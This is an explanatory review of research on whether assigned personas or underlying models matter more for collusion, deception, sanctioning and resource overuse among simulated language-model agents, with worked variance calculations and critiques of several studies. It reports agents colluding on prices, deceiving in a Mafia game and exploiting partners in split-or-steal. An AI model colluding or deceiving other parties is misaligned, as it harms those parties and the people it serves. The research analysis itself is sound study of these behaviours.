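# How far assigned personas change collusion, deception and sanctioning among language-model agents

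## What an assigned persona is and how its effect is measured

A large language model is software that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. It becomes an agent when a developer connects it to a task where its text counts as an action, such as naming a price, sending a message, casting a vote or taking fish from a lake. Researchers put several agents into a simulated market, game or social network and record what the group does. Some want to know how artificial agents will behave once companies let them trade and negotiate with one another. Others use the agents as cheap substitutes for people. Either way, the experiment often begins with a few lines of text that give each agent an identity.

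An assigned persona is text in an agent's prompt that describes the agent by personality, occupation or motive. The underlying model is the language model that runs the agent. A researcher can change the persona by editing a sentence or a paragraph, without switching to a different model. Either change can alter whether a group of agents colludes, deceives, punishes or exhausts a shared resource, and researchers disagree about which has the larger effect.

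### The prompt and the persona

A typical prompt has a system message, which holds standing instructions, including the persona, and a user message, which describes the current situation. *When Identity Overrides Incentives* (Manoranjan and Gaikwad, 2026) uses this layout for a game about environmental policy with four roles: an industrialist, a government, an activist and a citizen. The system message gives the agent's name and role description and ends by telling it to decide on a concrete action. The user message gives the scenario, any conversation so far, the two permitted actions and the reply format. The experimenters prompt the same model once for each role, without showing any agent the others' choices, and combine the four answers into one outcome.

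A personality persona describes a temperament, as in the invented example "You are a warm, trusting person who dislikes conflict." Many researchers take the wording from the Big Five, a psychological model that scores people on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. In *Personality-Driven Decision-Making in LLM-Based Autonomous Agents*, Newsham and Prince (2025) wrote one statement for each end of each trait, ten in all. One is "Imagine you are an extraverted person, characterised by being outgoing, energetic, public."

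An occupation persona gives the agent a job, as in the invented example "You are a harbour master." Some are much longer, such as the mathematician persona in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025), which includes lists of the profession's core and supplemental tasks.

A motive persona is the part of a prompt that describes what the agent wants. An invented example is "You care about your own firm's profit and nothing else." In practice the kinds overlap. Manoranjan and Gaikwad's industrialist has both an occupation, running a manufacturing conglomerate, and a motive, a preference for profitability and flexibility. If that agent behaves differently from one without the persona, the experiment cannot show which part caused the difference. Other personas fit none of the three kinds neatly. Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous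 LLM Simulations*, built theirs from accounts on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, and gave each agent a display name, a short biography and up to five earlier posts.

### What counts as no persona

To measure a persona's effect, experimenters run the same task without one, and they differ on what "without" means. Newsham and Prince simply leave the personality statement out. The baseline in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* is "You are a helpful assistant". Manoranjan and Gaikwad replace the persona with a text that calls the agent a numbered player in a strategic game and tells it to choose on the basis of payoff information, the payoffs being the numerical rewards for each outcome. Their comparison therefore changes two things: the agent loses a role and gains an instruction to think strategically. (In their main text the role labels stay in both conditions,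 which is hard to square with the numbered players in their appendix.)

For *The Assistant Axis* (2026), researchers prompted three models to play 275 roles, from editor to jester, and located the models' default Assistant character in the same internal space as those roles. On this account, an agent with no assigned persona is playing the Assistant, so it is not a neutral baseline. There is little reason to expect every developer's Assistant to be equally ready to collude or punish, so the same persona can shift each model from a different starting point.

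A model can also fail to adopt its assigned persona, so without a check, a finding of no effect might mean only that the model ignored the persona. The same researchers had a second model judge whether each answer played the role fully, partly or not at all. Roytburg and Ippolito trained a classifier to identify, from the text alone, which of 43 personas had written a post or comment. It was right 32.6% of the time, against 2.3% by chance, which is good evidence that the personas affected the writing.

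### Counting the four outcomes

Collusion is coordination by some agents for their own gain at the expense of others or of the assigned task. In a pricing game, an experimenter can measure the share of runs in which prices stay above the competitive level, or how far above it they stay. If agents can talk, the experimenter may instead measure the share of runs in which they agree on a secret plan. Only the price measures can detect agents that settle on high prices without communicating.

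Deception is behaviour that leads another agent to a false belief, either by a false statement or by withholding information. It can be counted directly by comparing each message with what its sender knew at the time, though this works better for lies than for omissions. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) instead has agents play Mafia, a party game with a hidden hostile team, and then has a detector model try to identify the two mafia players from the record of play. Deception is rated as better when the detector fails more often. This measures skill rather than frequency, and a persona could plausibly make an agent lie more often but less well.

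Sanctioning means giving something up, or using a power, to penalise another agent for what it did. Experimenters can measure the share of opportunities to sanction that an agent uses, how much it gives up to do so, or how often its target had broken a rule. Resource overuse means taking from a shared, renewable resource faster than it can recover. The usual measures would be the share of runs in which the stock collapses, the number of rounds it lasts, and the amount taken beyond regrowth. A collapse rate is easy to interpret, but it doesn't distinguish a group that nearly exhausts the stock from one that barely uses it.

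The size of an effect can also depend heavily on whether a study counts agents or groups. Manoranjan and Gaikwad record a "Tragedy of the Commons" only when all four agents take the self-interested action. In scenarios whose payoffs favoured that result, agents with personas running on two versions of Qwen, a model family from Alibaba, almost never reached it, although individually they chose the green action only 40–59% of the time. A hypothetical example shows why the two measures differ. If four agents each choose selfishly half the time, independently of one another, all four do so in 0.5⁴, or 6%, of runs. If each instead does so 97% of the time, still independently, all four do so in 0.97⁴, or 89%, of runs. A 47-point rise in the individual rate therefore raises the group rate by about 82 points.

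### Measures of effect size

The percentage-point difference is one rate minus another. If agents collude in 85% of runs with a ruthless persona and 5% with a neutral one, the difference is 80 points. It is the easiest measure to read, but it applies only to rates.

For quantities such as prices and catches, researchers often use the standardised difference, which is the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation (roughly how far a single run typically falls from its average). Suppose a greedy persona raises the average catch by 10 tonnes in each of two models. If the standard deviation is 5 tonnes for one model and 20 tonnes for the other, the standardised differences are 2 and 0.5.

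A correlation measures how closely the outcome follows the persona, from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect one, with a minus sign when the relation is reversed. Cramér's V is a version for categories and has no sign. Manoranjan and Gaikwad report a V of 0.93 for the larger Qwen model, which reached the tragedy outcome in 90% of runs in one condition and almost never in the other three. The four conditions varied both the persona and whether agents saw the payoffs, so this V does not measure the effect of the persona alone. Llama-8B, a model from Meta, never reached the outcome, so there was no variation to correlate with the persona or anything else.

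The variance share, which papers usually write as R² or η², is the fraction of all variation in an outcome that one factor accounts for. *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (Hu and Collier, 2024) used it to study people's answers, with "persona" defined broadly to include demographics, attitudes and habits. These variables explained at most 10.6% of the variation in how people rated texts for qualities such as toxicity or politeness, but 72% of the variation in the vote in the 2012 US presidential election. Both figures describe human answers rather than agents' actions, but they show that a variance share depends on the question as well as the persona.

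Which of two factors has the larger effect can depend on the measure. In an invented example, a persona raises collusion from 45% to 55%, and a change of model raises it from 0% to 5%. The persona has the larger effect in percentage points, 10 against 5. But with equal numbers of runs in each condition, the model change has the stronger correlation with collusion, about 0.16 against 0.10, because collusion varies less for other reasons when it is rare.

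Scatter in a model's outputs causes a similar problem. In the fishing example, the persona moved both models by 10 tonnes, but it accounts for 50% of the variance in the steady model and about 6% in the erratic one. *LLM-Generated Counterfactual Stress Scenarios for Portfolio Risk Simulation via Hybrid Prompt-RAG Pipeline* (2025) ran into this problem in finance. Its Llama outputs scattered four to seven times as widely as its GPT outputs under the same severity instruction, which would lower the share of Llama's variance explained by the instruction even if the instruction had moved both models equally. The authors withdrew the conclusion they had drawn from Llama's lower share.

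Whether the model or the persona explains more of the variation can also depend on the outcome measure. In Roytburg and Ippolito's simulated social networks with two models, the model explained 10.2% of the variation in comments per post and the persona explained 8.6%. Persona explained more of the variation in total comments, largely because it was a proxy for how much an agent posted.

With enough runs, even a small difference will be statistically significant, so significance cannot replace any of these measures. Newsham and Prince had agents work through 500 to-do lists and compared the order of the completed tasks with the original order. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, 41 of 50 comparisons with the baseline were significant, but no personality changed the average edit distance by more than 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1.

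### An invented two-by-two example

Suppose an experimenter gives two models a neutral and a ruthless persona and records how often their agents collude. All the figures are invented.

| | Neutral persona | Ruthless persona | Model average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5% | 85% | 45% |
| Model B | 5% | 15% | 10% |
| Persona average | 5% | 50% | 27.5% |

The variation between the four cells splits into three parts. The two persona averages, 5 and 50, each lie 22.5 points from the overall average of 27.5. Squaring that distance and counting it once for each of the four cells gives 4 × 22.5² = 2,025. The two model averages, 45 and 10, each lie 17.5 points from the overall average, which gives 4 × 17.5² = 1,225.

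The remaining component is the interaction, the extent to which a persona's effect differs between models. If the persona and model effects simply added up, model A with the neutral persona would collude in 27.5 + 17.5 − 22.5 = 22.5% of runs. The actual figure is 5%, which is 17.5 points lower. The other three cells also differ from their predicted values by 17.5 points, so the interaction is also 4 × 17.5² = 1,225. The total is 4,475, of which persona accounts for 45%, model for 27% and interaction for 27%. These shares sum to 99% because of rounding.

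Model C colludes in 90% of runs with the neutral persona and 95% with the ruthless one. If it replaces model B, the overall average rises to 68.75%. The persona averages are 47.5% and 90%, each 21.25 points from the overall average. The model averages are 45% and 92.5%, each 23.75 points from the overall average, and each cell differs from the additive prediction by 18.75 points.

| Models compared | Persona | Model | Interaction | Total |
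|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4 × 22.5² = 2,025 (45%) | 4 × 17.5² = 1,225 (27%) | 4 × 17.5² = 1,225 (27%) | 4,475 |
| A and C | 4 × 21.25² = 1,806.25 (33%) | 4 × 23.75² = 2,256.25 (41%) | 4 × 18.75² = 1,406.25 (26%) | 5,468.75 |

The model now has a larger effect than the persona, although both personas and model A's behavior are unchanged. The ruthless persona moves B and C by similarly small amounts, 10 and 5 points, but C colludes almost regardless of persona, so its collusion rate is far from A's. An experimenter could just as easily change the ranking by replacing the ruthless persona with a mildly competitive one. The sums leave out variation between runs within a cell, which a full statistical model would have to include.

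A ranking of persona against model applies to a particular set of personas, set of models and task. It depends on whether an outcome varies more across those personas than across those models. An experiment that varies only one of the two cannot settle this, and neither can a finding that a persona shifts every model in the same direction. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026) reports that Sakai and colleagues (2026) gave Big Five personalities to three OpenAI models in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying a cooperative partner, and that agreeableness could lead to cooperation in all three. That result would be compatible with a shift of 5 points in one model and 60 in another.

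Research results support three positions on whether an agent's persona or its underlying model matters more. The first is that the persona matters more, because changing it can change a group's outcome while the model stays the same. The second is that the model matters more, because each model has tendencies that persist under any persona. The third is that neither matters more in general, and a persona's effect depends on the model and the task.

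## The case that personas matter more than the choice of model

Suppose a company tests a group of agents, is satisfied with the results, and then rewrites each agent's assigned persona. If the rewrite changes the group's behavior more than switching to another developer's model would have, a safety test of the model does little to predict what the group will do. Researchers who argue that personas matter more need to show that, on the same task, changing the persona affects the outcome more than changing the model does, even if models also differ.

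One reason to expect personas to matter more than the model in groups is that an experimenter usually gives every agent a persona, so one edit to the setup can influence all of them at once. Many group outcomes occur only if all the agents act alike. The environmental policy study by Manoranjan and Gaikwad, also circulated as *When Personas Override Payoffs*, is a good test because it varied both the persona and the model while holding the scenarios fixed.

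### The environmental policy game

The industrialist in this game chooses between polluting and clean production, and the government decides whether to regulate. The activist decides whether to campaign, and the citizen either pays more for green products or buys cheap ones. Two of the 16 possible combinations have names: the "Green Transition", in which all four agents take the environmental option, and the "Tragedy of the Commons", in which none does.

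Manoranjan and Gaikwad score a run by whether the four agents' choices form a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could raise its own payoff by switching while the others stay put. In their payoff table for a debt crisis, the industrialist gets 15.0 when all four agents take the self-interested option and would get −0.5 if it alone switched to clean production, so it has no reason to switch. This "tragedy" outcome is an equilibrium if the other three players have no reason to switch either. When all four take the green option, the industrialist gets 3.0 but could get 9.5 by polluting, so the green outcome isn't an equilibrium in this scenario.

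"Tragedy" is a slightly misleading name for this outcome. In the usual commons problem, everyone would be better off if everyone held back, but this industrialist gets five times as much from the tragedy as from the green outcome. There is also no stock of fish or timber to deplete, unlike in the harvesting simulations that bear more directly on resource overuse.

In 41 of the study's 53 scenarios, the green outcome is an equilibrium and the tragedy is not. The reverse is true in the other 12. GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, wrote stories to match the payoffs, and the researchers filtered them. In one of the tragedy scenarios, a trade embargo has cut off the parts needed for clean production, and polluting is seven times as profitable. In one of the green scenarios, a carbon tax of $200 a ton costs polluters more than their profits.

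Each scenario ran with and without role descriptions, and with the payoff table shown or hidden. Agents that could not see the payoff table had to infer their incentives from the story. With five repetitions, each model played 205 green and 60 tragedy runs in each of the four conditions. The results table gives the share of tragedy runs that ended in equilibrium.

| Model | Persona, payoffs hidden | Persona, payoffs shown | No persona, payoffs hidden | No persona, payoffs shown |
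|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Qwen-7B | 6.7% | 0% | 6.7% | 65% |
| Llama-8B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With personas, the four models reached the tragedy equilibrium in a combined 4 of 480 runs. When the experimenters removed the personas and showed the payoffs, the larger Qwen model reached it in 54 of 60 runs. Manoranjan and Gaikwad conclude that a single yes-or-no design choice can change the equilibrium rate by up to 90 percentage points, and they argue that developers should treat such choices as governance decisions.

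One published rationale shows a role description influencing a model's choice. In a scenario with a 12% fall in GDP and 20% unemployment, Qwen-7B, playing an industrialist, acknowledged that polluting would pay better in the short term but chose clean production, citing its role, long-term stability and corporate responsibility. The role description mentions only a preference for profitability and flexibility and a fear that scandals could bring harsh regulation, so the model supplied much of the ethical reasoning.

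### The same change in the green scenarios

Agents without personas were not simply following the payoffs, because they reached equilibrium less often when shown payoffs that favored the green outcome than when those payoffs were hidden. Showing the payoffs in these green runs lowered the equilibrium rate from 96.1% to 16.6% for Qwen-32B, from 95.6% to 52.7% for Qwen-7B, from 98.0% to 50.2% for Mistral-7B, and from 97.6% to 93.2% for Llama-8B.

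These falls measure the effect of showing the payoffs, since none of the agents had a persona. To isolate the effect of personas, we have to compare runs with and without them while the payoffs stay visible. Qwen-32B then reached equilibrium 74.6% of the time with personas and 16.6% without. That 58-point difference is still very large, but it runs opposite to the tragedy result, since here the personas helped the group reach equilibrium. Personas hardly mattered when the payoffs were hidden, as the two Qwen models together reached equilibrium in 379 of 410 green runs with personas and 393 without.

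Manoranjan and Gaikwad interpret both results as a sign that agents without personas respond more to explicit payoffs. This fits the tragedy scenarios better than the green ones, where the payoffs were explicit and Qwen-32B usually missed the equilibrium they supported. Removing the persona may also have made the self-interested option more attractive regardless of the payoffs. Even a moderate shift of that kind in each agent would produce a larger drop in the group score. If four independent agents each chose green 64% of the time instead of 93%, the rate at which all four chose it would fall from about 75% to about 17%.

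The near-absence of tragedies with personas is weak evidence for a similar reason. A tragedy can occur only if the activist stays silent, and the activist's persona describes someone who coordinates "civil society pressure for ambitious climate action". An activist who always campaigned would keep the tragedy rate at zero even if the other three agents followed their payoffs perfectly. The group score does not show whether all four personas changed behavior or only the activist's did.

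The paper also reports that over 99% of the equilibria groups reached with personas were green. But the authors label each equilibrium by the type of scenario in which it occurred, so this mostly repeats the finding that groups succeeded in green scenarios and failed in tragedy ones. For Qwen-32B without personas and with visible payoffs, the text gives the share of tragedy equilibria as 88.6%, but the counts in the appendix (54 out of 88) give 61%. For Qwen-7B, the text gives 39.6% and the counts give 27%.

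### What else changed with the persona

The neutral text in the appendix replaced the persona with an instruction to play strategically, but it also named the Nash equilibrium, the outcome the experimenters were scoring. Some of the 90-point difference may therefore come from telling agents what to look for. However, according to the appendix, agents who saw the payoffs were also told to identify a Nash equilibrium. If that included the agents with personas, the persona effect would be harder to dismiss, because those agents had the same target and still never reached it in the tragedy scenarios.

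The neutral text describes both actions in the same words, as a best response to the others' expected actions. Elsewhere the appendix describes polluting as a way to "Maximize profit via lax pollution controls", which sounds disreputable. If the neutral wording replaced that description, the experimenters removed a moral cue along with the persona.

Without personas, the players kept their role labels, so Llama-8B could still reason about what happens when the government regulates, the activist campaigns and the citizens go along. The comparison is therefore between roles with a description and roles with only a label. The measured effect is probably smaller than it would be in a comparison with anonymous players, but the size of the difference is unknown without running that condition.

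The paper cites the agents' written reasoning as evidence of how the effect works. Qwen-32B used words such as "strategy" and "coordinate" 368 times when it had no persona and saw the payoffs, and never in the other three conditions. This is weak evidence, because the neutral prompt contains the phrase "strategic game". Llama and Mistral also used plenty of game-theory vocabulary when they saw the payoffs, but neither reached a tragedy equilibrium.

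### How large the gap between models is

Llama-8B's results fit poorly with the view that personas matter more than the choice of model. Its equilibrium rate in the tragedy scenarios was zero in every condition, and its rate in the green scenarios stayed above 93% without personas. Mistral-7B's rate also stayed at zero in the tragedy scenarios. With personas removed and payoffs shown, Qwen-32B and Llama-8B differed by 90 percentage points in the tragedy scenarios, exactly the difference that personas made to Qwen-32B. In the green scenarios the two models differed by about 77 points, more than the 58-point persona effect.

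We can apply the variance split from the invented two-by-two example to the tragedy scenarios with payoffs shown. Of the eight cells (four models, each with and without personas), only two are above zero.

| Source of variation | Sum of squares | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | 3,003 | 32% |
| Model | 3,159 | 34% |
| Interaction | 3,159 | 34% |

This is close to a three-way tie, and the persona does not have a larger effect than the model even in the condition that produced the 90-point headline figure. The set also includes two Qwen models, so a persona effect specific to Qwen counts twice. If the experimenters had picked Llama, Mistral and two others like them, they would have found no persona effect in these scenarios.

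A defender of this view could reply that Llama and Mistral failed because they could not read the payoff table, which listed all 16 combinations. Manoranjan and Gaikwad concede that the table may be hard to process. All four models are small and fairly old, with between 7 and 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). If stronger models all read the table correctly, the gap between them might shrink, leaving the persona as the main source of variation. That is a reasonable guess, but this study has no evidence for it.

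### Seven wordings of the personas

Manoranjan and Gaikwad also rewrote the persona descriptions in seven ways while keeping the payoffs fixed. Across the seven versions, scenarios produced an average of 2.2 to 2.4 different outcomes, depending on the model, and some produced five. The difference between models was not significant (p = 0.27). So even Llama, whose behavior hardly changed when its personas were removed, seems to have been about as sensitive to their wording as the other models.

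This part of the study bears most directly on the claim that one line of prompt can redirect a group, but it supports only a modest version of that claim. A count of different outcomes does not show how often each one occurred, so six versions might agree almost every time while the seventh differs. Agents also vary from run to run under the same prompt, and the comparison between models cannot separate that variation from the effect of wording. Running a single wording seven times would have provided a baseline for that variation.

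### A chair's persona against a change of model

Bai, Zhang and Wang (2026) make a more direct comparison in *Consistent but Biased*. They built a simulated spine surgery department of seven agents and had it discuss 20 published cases of degenerative cervical myelopathy, in which wear in the neck compresses the spinal cord. A resident, a radiologist, a neurologist and other specialists report on the patient. A deputy then raises options and objections, and the chair alone decides.

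The experimenters generated the specialists' reports on each case once and replayed them word for word in every run. They changed only the prompts of the chair and the deputy. The chair either had no persona or was consultative, autocratic or avoidant, and the deputy's prompt described how to behave toward that kind of chair. They told the chair with no persona only that no particular way of running the meeting was prescribed. That prompt is a much cleaner baseline than an instruction to find an equilibrium.

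Without a persona, the chair chose to operate immediately in 57% of runs. The autocratic chair did so in 93% and the avoidant chair in 2%, a range of 91 percentage points. To test the effect of the model, Bai and colleagues reran ten of the cases with the chair and deputy on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-terra instead of DeepSeek's deepseek-v4-pro. Each persona's rate changed by 3 to 20 points. They conclude that, for these two models, the chair's persona mattered more than the choice of model.

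This is good evidence for the view, and it comes from models that are newer and much more capable than those in the environmental game. But the estimate of the model effect is rough. The experimenters ran each of the ten cases only once per persona on the second model, so a single decision changes the result by 10 points. They also compared only two models, and a third that nearly always operated, or nearly always waited, could produce a gap between models as wide as the one between personas.

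The personas were also close to being orders. Bai and colleagues told the autocratic chair to rule quickly and the avoidant chair to magnify the risks, seek more evidence and prefer the non-operative option. A chair that then puts off surgery is following instructions, which most capable models do well. The researchers anticipated this objection and wrote a second set of personas that described only temperament and motive, not treatment, tests or how to run the meeting. In this set, the avoidant chair was anxious and worried about who would take the blame.

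These descriptions preserved 57% of the autocratic persona's effect on immediate surgery and 76% of the avoidant persona's, which implies rates of roughly 78% and 15%. Personality alone therefore had a large effect on the decision, but it had less effect on misconduct. The autocratic chair ignored red flags and dropped its backup plans, and the avoidant chair habitually passed the decision to the family, only when their personas contained explicit rules. Temperament changes how fast an agent decides, but that doesn't show that a ruthless temperament leads to deception or collusion.

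The department is limited evidence about groups for two reasons. The chair alone made the decision, so its persona did not have to overcome any other agent's. The personas also mostly changed the timing of surgery, since the chair still planned it, either at once or after more tests, in 88–100% of decisions. The outcome with a 91-point range is the one most sensitive to a hasty or hesitant chair.

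### Self-descriptions and group behavior

The figures that most strongly favor personas come from a study of single agents. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) gave seven models personas with low, moderate or high levels of ADHD symptoms, or no persona. Each agent wrote about a working day and filled in a symptom questionnaire scored from 0 to 36. Three of the seven models then rated the texts without knowing the persona. Across 3,473 conversations, the persona accounted for 92.3% of the variance in the agents' own scores and the model for 0.3%. In the observer ratings, the persona accounted for 89.5% and the model for 2.6%.

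Those shares are so high partly because the questionnaire covers the same traits that the prompt lists. Average self-reported scores ranged from 1.2 for the low persona to 29.0 for the high one, a spread that makes any difference between models look small. Yet among agents with the moderate persona, observer ratings averaged 10.0 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 18.6 for GPT 5.1. The task also gave agents no reason to depart from their personas, such as a profit to make or a rival to punish.

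The personas also faded over 18-turn conversations. The high-symptom agents kept describing themselves the same way, but observer ratings of their text fell by an average of 3.5 points between turns 6 and 18. The drop was 5.5 points for GPT 5.1 and 1.6 for Claude. A persona effect measured in a one-shot game, like the environmental one, may therefore overstate the effect that would remain after many rounds, and by different amounts for different models.

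The strength of a persona in a model's writing may also be a poor guide to how much the persona changes the model's actions. Roytburg and Ippolito studied engagement on simulated social networks, and their work suggests that the model matters more than the persona. Their classifier recognized personas best in text by Google's Gemma and Mistral's Magistral, and worst in text by Qwen. Yet in the environmental game, personas changed Qwen's behavior more than that of the other models. The model versions and tasks differ, so this comparison is only suggestive. Bai and colleagues also cite a simulated tumor board in which specialist role prompts changed GPT-5's language but not its decisions.

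Finally, giving agents personas at all may matter more than which personas they get. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) tested whether particular personas affected how well a group coordinated. Neither the presence of particular personas nor the diversity of the personas had a detectable effect on the group's performance (p = 0.24 for presence) or on the number of rounds it took to succeed (p = 0.14 for presence). The authors suggest that personas help mainly by giving otherwise identical agents a way to differentiate themselves. The test could have missed a modest effect, and these personas were not written to pull the group toward opposite decisions, as the autocratic and avoidant chairs were. But if the suggestion is right, rewriting one line of a persona will often have a much smaller effect than giving the agents personas in the first place.

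## The case that the underlying model matters more

If a company builds its agents on another developer's model, the group's behavior can change when the developer replaces that model, even if the personas stay the same. Researchers who think the model matters more would expect this, because a persona is a short text and the model has tendencies from training, such as how much it writes and how readily it cooperates. If those tendencies usually outweigh the persona, a safety test of the model is good evidence about any group of agents that runs on it.

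The most direct test is to give the same persona to several models in turn and keep everything else fixed. Roytburg and Ippolito did this in 214 simulated social networks and concluded that the attention an agent received depended more on its model than on its persona.

### The same personas on different models

Each network has 20, 30 or 40 agents, divided equally among two, three or four models, and no prompt names a model. The researchers split the personas into equal groups, assign a model to each group, run the simulation, then rerun it with the models swapped between groups. This rotation keeps a model from seeming popular just because it got the most appealing personas.

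The five models are openly available and have roughly 20 to 32 billion parameters: OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, Google's Gemma-4-31B, Mistral's Magistral-Small, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and Z.ai's GLM-4-32B. A run lasts 100 steps, and about 30% of the agents act in each step. An active agent sees a feed of posts and either comments or writes a new post. If the agents on one model exceed their fair share of posts by more than five percentage points, the simulator temporarily stops them from posting.

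The main outcome is the number of comments an agent receives from others for each post it writes. Agents with the same persona averaged 11.5 comments per post on gpt-oss and 8.9 on Magistral. In the two- and three-way networks that included gpt-oss, its agents received the most comments on average in 94% of runs.

### How much variation the model explains

Roytburg and Ippolito calculated variance shares in two ways. For the first, they fitted a regression to all the data and measured how well it matched those data. For the second, cross-validation, they fitted the regression to four-fifths of the data and tested its predictions on the remaining fifth, after adjusting for differences between runs. A negative share in the second test means the predictions were worse than guessing the average.

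| Models in the network | Persona, same data | Model, same data | Persona, held-out data | Model, held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 8.6% | 10.2% | 6.8% | 6.7% |
| Three | 7.0% | 15.6% | 2.5% | 14.9% |
| Four | 5.6% | 31.7% | −7.0% | 31.6% |

With two models, persona and model tie on the held-out test. With three or four, the model is far ahead, and the held-out figures favor it more than the other figures do because the study has 43 personas and only five models. A regression with 43 categories will seem to explain some of the variation even if the categories are meaningless. The four-way runs supplied 838 records, each covering one agent in one run, so chance alone would give the personas about 42/837, or 5%, of the variation. Their actual share of 5.6% is barely higher.

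The paper's figures do not support its stronger claim that changing the model makes engagement vary far more than changing the persona does. It bases this claim on the finding that more than 90% of the variation in engagement occurs within personas. But that variation reflects everything other than the persona, including chance and differences between runs. In the two-way networks, the model explained only about a tenth of the total variation, while the run an agent was in explained 35%.

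### One unusually popular model

The share of variation explained by the underlying model grows from 10.2% to 31.7%, largely because of gpt-oss. Whether an agent ran on gpt-oss explains, by itself, 0.8% of the variation in two-way networks, 9.3% in three-way networks and 28.8% in four-way networks. Part of the increase reflects which models were present. By my count from the design, gpt-oss was in 40 of the 100 two-way runs and 54 of the 90 three-way runs, but in all 24 of the four-way runs behind the 31.7% figure.

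Gpt-oss agents led in 58 of the 63 four-way runs, which covered four different combinations of models, so their popularity did not depend on that one combination.

To check whether a single model was responsible for the result, Roytburg and Ippolito repeated the analysis five times, each time leaving out every run that contained a different model.

| Model left out | Persona, two-way | Model, two-way | Persona, three-way | Model, three-way |
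|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6% | 10.2% | 7.0% | 15.6% |
| Qwen | 12.4% | 6.2% | 14.2% | 19.2% |
| gpt-oss | 10.4% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 9.3% |
| Magistral | 9.2% | 25.2% | 8.4% | 18.8% |
| GLM-4 | 13.3% | 2.3% | 9.0% | 10.7% |
| Gemma | 7.8% | 8.1% | 6.8% | 18.9% |

Persona leads in three of the ten reduced analyses, most clearly in two-way networks without GLM-4, where it explains 13.3% against the model's 2.3%. These figures have the same bias toward persona as the earlier same-data figures. A rough correction for chance would put the model ahead in the three-way networks without gpt-oss, but persona would still lead in the two-way networks without GLM-4 and in those without Qwen. In two-way networks, the model's share ranges from 2.3% to 25.2% depending on which model the researchers leave out, so the size of the model effect mostly reflects their choice of models.

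The paper nevertheless reports that model choice matters more than persona in every reduced analysis. In that comparison, the measure of model choice covers the other models in the network as well as the agent's own. Including them is reasonable, since an agent will receive more comments if its neighbors run on a model that comments often. But the persona measure covers only the agent's own persona, so the comparison favors model choice.

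### Why some models attracted more comments

The text of the posts accounted for most of the predictable variation in engagement. Once the regression included post length and writing style, the language model added 0.1 percentage points to the variance explained and the persona added 0.8. Post length alone accounted for about half of gpt-oss's advantage. A persona that told agents to write long, technical posts might therefore reproduce much of the model effect, though the study did not include one.

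The model was also easier to identify than the persona from an agent's choice of words. A classifier identified the correct model for 92% of posts and comments, and for 90% when the personas were absent from its training data. It identified the correct persona for 32.6%, although it had to choose among 43 personas and only five models.

The ranking changed with the way the text was represented. Using a general-purpose tool that represents meaning, the researchers could identify an agent's persona 83% of the time and its model 79% of the time. Using a tool that represents only style, they could identify the persona 22% of the time and the model 76% of the time. Personas mostly affected what agents wrote about, while models affected how they wrote. The model will therefore tend to matter more for outcomes that depend on style, as engagement seems to. Collusion probably depends more on an agent's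 goals than on its prose, so there is little reason to assume the same ranking applies.

Which model got the most attention also depended on the rules of the simulation. In a small set of extra runs without the posting limit, GLM-4 agents wrote 74–83% of all posts. In the three-way version that included gpt-oss, GLM-4 became the most engaged-with model, and gpt-oss fell below its fair share of comments. The underlying model still had a large effect on who got attention, but a test under one set of rules may be a poor guide to which model will dominate under another.

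### Models that split almost regardless of persona

Exploiting a partner in a game is closer to misconduct than engagement is. In *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, Leon and colleagues had agents play 15 rounds against a "virtual human", a second agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. In each round the two talk, then choose at the same time to split or steal. If both split, each gets 3 points, and if both steal, each gets 1. If only one steals, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

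Stealing earns more points than splitting in any single round, whatever the partner does. But over the whole game, two players who always split earn 45 points each, compared with 15 each if they always steal. An agent that keeps splitting could be generous or trying to raise its own long-run score.

The researchers wrote 20 personas, including a car salesman who always thinks of his own financial gain, an unemployed man with debts, and a teacher who always keeps her word. Each persona played on four small models: Ministral 3B, Phi-4 14B, Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 4 E4B. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how random a model's text is, to either 0.3 or 0.7. They ran one session for each combination of persona, model and temperature, for a total of 160.

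Both players split in about 74% of rounds, and one exploited the other in fewer than 11%. Phi-4 and Ministral agents split in every round of most sessions, at both temperatures. The two Gemma models varied more, sometimes copying their partner's last move and sometimes stealing for the rest of the game after a betrayal. This fits the view that the model limits how far a persona can change behavior. The environmental game also fits this view, because the 90-point persona effect found there did not appear in Llama or Mistral.

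Personas still made some difference. Agents with trusting or dutiful personas cooperated most consistently, and those in a group labeled "Analytical" exploited their partner most often. But that group had only two personas, one of them a gambler who preferred high rewards to safety, while the prosocial, self-interested and emotionally reactive groups had five each. The result is therefore weak evidence about analytical people in general. The averages combine models that hardly responded to personas with models that did, so they probably understate the effect on the Gemma agents.

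Another weakness is that the virtual human's prompt specified how it should talk but not how it should play, so it could respond differently to different agents, and its cooperation may have encouraged theirs. Ministral agents often announced their decision at the end of the conversation, which gave their partner advance notice. The stable results across temperatures are limited evidence of robustness, because the researchers varied the temperature only for the conversation and set it to zero for the decision. All the sessions were in European Portuguese.

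The paper does not measure how much of the variance comes from the model and how much from the persona, so its results cannot show which matters more. Its evidence for a strong model effect is that two of the four models had a strong default behavior that rarely changed when they were given self-interested personas. Both are small models, with 3 and 14 billion parameters, and may be worse at following a persona than the much larger models that companies now use as agents.

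### Which persona, or any persona at all

Another argument that the model matters more is that persona details sometimes make no measurable difference. In Riedl's *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, ten agents each guess a number from 0 to 50, and the group succeeds if the guesses add up to a hidden target. The agents cannot communicate, and after each round they learn only whether their total was too high or too low. If they all adjust the same way, the total swings back and forth past the target, so they need to behave differently from one another.

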